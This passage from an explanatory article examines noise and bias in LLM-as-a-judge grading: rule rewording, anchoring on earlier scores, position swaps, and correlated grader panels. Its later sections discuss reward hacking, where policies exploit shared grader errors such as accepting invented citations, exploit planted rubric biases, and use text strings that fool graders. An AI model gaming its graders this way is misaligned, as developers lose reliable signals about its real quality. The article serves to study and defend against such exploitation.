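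A panel can still agree on a wrong verdict. On some conversations, the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, so a panel could be unanimous under either reading.

### Rewriting the rule

A developer can also change the rule, as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. For this test, He and colleagues ran a single grader, Qwen2.5-32B, under each of the 12 readings. They had a smaller model propose new wordings and selected those that reduced the disagreement between readings. In one version, they trained the smaller model with a reward for lower entropy and a penalty for changing too much of the text.

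| Subject of the rule | Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | must discourage and oppose | must not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | must respect | must not infringe upon | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | must respect | must not contain content that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
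| Threats to humanity | must minimise | must prioritise actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks for humanity | must minimise | must prioritise actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty with a prohibition. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so a literal reader could fail it under the original rule, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. Both would pass it under the revised rule, but they agree partly because the new rule requires less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a neutral description of torture might fail the original rule and pass the revised one.

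A rule would also score zero entropy if every reply satisfied it, or if none did. He et al. acknowledge that rewriting a rule for consistency doesn't guarantee that it matches what its author intended. The test also covers only one model under 12 instructions, so it doesn't show how much the new wordings would increase agreement between different models.

### An earlier score is not a precedent

A grader can also see a previous verdict on the answer it is grading, which happens when software sends a revised answer back for another check and leaves the old score in the prompt. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses an old definition of precedent as a previous case that serves as an example or rule for later ones. The old score isn't a precedent in this sense because it comes from the same case. A grader can learn something about the standard from a decision about another case, whereas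 an earlier score of the same answer gives it a conclusion with no reason to believe it.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score affected the grades given by eight models. The models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the text.

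Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when they saw this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average grade fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The researchers ran each combination of model, text, condition and temperature 100 times, so the drop is not occasion noise and more runs would not remove it.

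It is less clear that the models moved their grades towards the specific earlier score. All the earlier scores were fails, and the prompt also changed in other ways, so the models may have reacted to learning that the text had failed before. An earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9 when GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, but higher earlier scores led to higher grades when it graded a summary.

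The group-relative method would cancel out the reduction if every answer in a training group had the same kind of score and lost the same amount. If only revised answers had that kind of score, they would score lower than first attempts of the same quality.

The researchers also used 441 messages that people had labelled for compliance with a company's rules. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the old label and 11.3% when shown the label. On the other 219 messages, seeing a false earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% and raised the share of its verdicts that matched the false label from 11.4% to 18.7%. Two graders that saw the same false label would therefore be more likely to agree on it.

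Telling the model to ignore the earlier verdict prevented the accuracy loss on those 219 messages but did not reduce the drop in the summary's grade. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made that drop larger. Removing the earlier score from the prompt is simpler and more reliable. An accurate earlier score could still be useful evidence, but a developer who wants a second opinion should ask for it before showing the grader the first one.

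### Running the grader again, or in the other order

Repeating a grade and averaging the results reduces occasion noise and nothing else. For *n* runs of one grader,

noise² = level² + pattern² + occasion² / n

In the invented court, level variance was 24, pattern variance 4 and occasion variance 9, a total of 37. Averaging nine decisions by the same judge would reduce this only to 24 + 4 + 1 = 29. Averaging one decision from each of nine independently chosen judges would divide the total by nine, to about 4.

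To counter position bias, a developer can show the grader each pair of answers in both orders and keep a verdict only if the same answer wins both times. Otherwise, the developer can call a tie or discard the pair. A grader that always picks the first answer would then produce only ties or discarded pairs. If a grader always picked the first answer on a fixed fifth of pairs and judged the rest correctly, the developer would lose the verdicts on that fifth and keep only correct ones.

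Swapping the order of the answers and discarding pairs where the verdict changes means grading every pair twice, and the discarded pairs are mostly the close ones that training needs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this would remove a quarter of the hard pairs in the tests by Feng and colleagues. Swapping also doesn't correct errors that favour the same answer in both positions, such as a preference for confident wording.

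### Nine graders and two votes

A panel of different models can reduce level and pattern noise, but only if the models make different mistakes. If the errors of *m* graders each have variance σ² and every pair of graders has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average error is

σ² (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

An average of *k* independent graders would have a variance of σ² / *k*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

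k = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If *r* = 0, every grader adds a full vote, and if *r* = 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. For values in between, the panel never counts as more than 1/*r* votes, however many graders it has.

| Graders | r = 0.21 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| No limit | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

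These three correlations come from real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the middle correlation among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

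Kohli compared the panel's majority verdict with its best member and with a simulated panel whose members were as accurate as the real ones but made independent errors.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same task, other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choose the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
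| Choose the better chatbot answer (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, between 2.15 and 2.18. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped either, as the three most similar pairs were all made up of models from different companies. Methods such as giving more accurate models more weight closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel.

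Part of the result depends on how Kohli defined an error. On an item that divides people, a model that disagrees with the majority may have a reasonable interpretation, yet nine models that share it are counted as making the same mistake. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of the people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison favours people because their own majority defines the right answer.

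Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their error correlation was 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. On 300 pairs about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual models averaged 71%.

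The lowest correlation in the table, 0.21, comes from a panel of five small open models, each prompted in two ways. Adding five of these weaker graders to six strong ones raised the panel's effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone. The effective number of votes describes how much an average of errors varies, so it can rise while the panel becomes less accurate.

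Counting correlated votes as separate evidence can also mislead a developer comparing two systems. Ten graders judging 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes. In one set of comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference between systems was significant 79% of the time when these votes were treated as 1,000 independent observations, but only 52% of the time when each pair was treated as one observation.

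Panels do better in some legal marking. Zubaer and colleagues cite a comparison of 27 models with German law examiners, in which the pooled marks of several models agreed with the examiners more closely than any single model's did, by up to 0.15 kappa. Averaging may suit marks on a scale better than yes-or-no verdicts, because one grader's severity can offset another's leniency. Both a panel and its best member are therefore worth testing against trusted answers. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples to choose a voting method for each of eight sets of factual claims, and chose a simple majority vote every time.

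### Can agreement make errors easier to exploit?

Random grading errors slow a policy's learning but contain no pattern for it to learn. If a precedent, rubric or panel leads every grader to adopt the same wrong reading of a rule, they will consistently accept bad answers that fit that reading, and the policy can learn to write them. By this argument, increasing agreement can make training worse by replacing random errors with ones the policy can exploit.

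The planted-error experiments, which mainly used arithmetic, support the claim that a policy learns from repeatable errors and not from random ones. He et al. show that shared readings and new wordings increase agreement, but they tested each on only five rules. There is good evidence that graders can agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

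A policy can exploit an error that graders share only if the error makes them accept bad answers that the policy actually writes. Model graders often accept bad answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. But policies do not find every such error. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in rubric graders. Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two.

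The word "random" is the weak point. When graders disagree because they read a rule differently, each grader's error already depends on a feature of the answer, and only the choice of grader is random.

If five graders apply a rule that answers must cite a source, and two of them accept an invented citation, then an invented citation passes 40% of the time when each answer goes to one grader at random. Inventing a source therefore raises a model's chance of passing on hard questions, where honest answers pass only 30% of the time, but lowers it on easy ones, where honest answers pass 70% of the time.

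A shared reading changes the 40% to 100% or 0%. If the developer settles on the lenient reading, inventing sources scores better than answering honestly on every question where honest answers sometimes fail, but it never does under the strict reading. A majority vote also settles on one reading, in this case the strict one. Agreement therefore makes the result for a whole class of answers depend on one choice. It doesn't create the error, and it makes the policy safer if that choice is right.

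The argument is strongest when nobody checks the panel's shared reading against anything outside the panel. Gupta and Joshi report that when a strong grader applied medical rubrics in training, graders working without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong grader's accuracy in applying the rubrics did not make up for what they left out. The kind of fault in a rubric also matters. In another study, reversing the criteria cut the policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less damage.

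Disagreement also helps developers find errors, much as conflicts between appeal courts draw attention to unsettled legal questions. Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and 63.1% of those where it was divided. A developer who checked only the 681 divided items would therefore find about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, or nearly 90%. An instruction that made the nine models agree without making them more accurate would take away this way of finding errors.

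A low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a few graders, the measured correlation can fall while the majority becomes less reliable. A policy only needs to fool enough graders to win the vote. Gupta and Joshi list voting panels as untested inside reinforcement learning, so the figures for panels come from fixed sets of answers rather than from a policy that is learning what the panel accepts.

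A developer who finds a repeatable error can at least correct it everywhere at once. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers collected short strings of text that made a grader accept wrong answers and trained the grader to reject them. The average number of wrong answers it accepted during training fell from 655 to 42. Before the change there had been eight collapses, and none recurred. But a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained graders 9% to 31% of the time.
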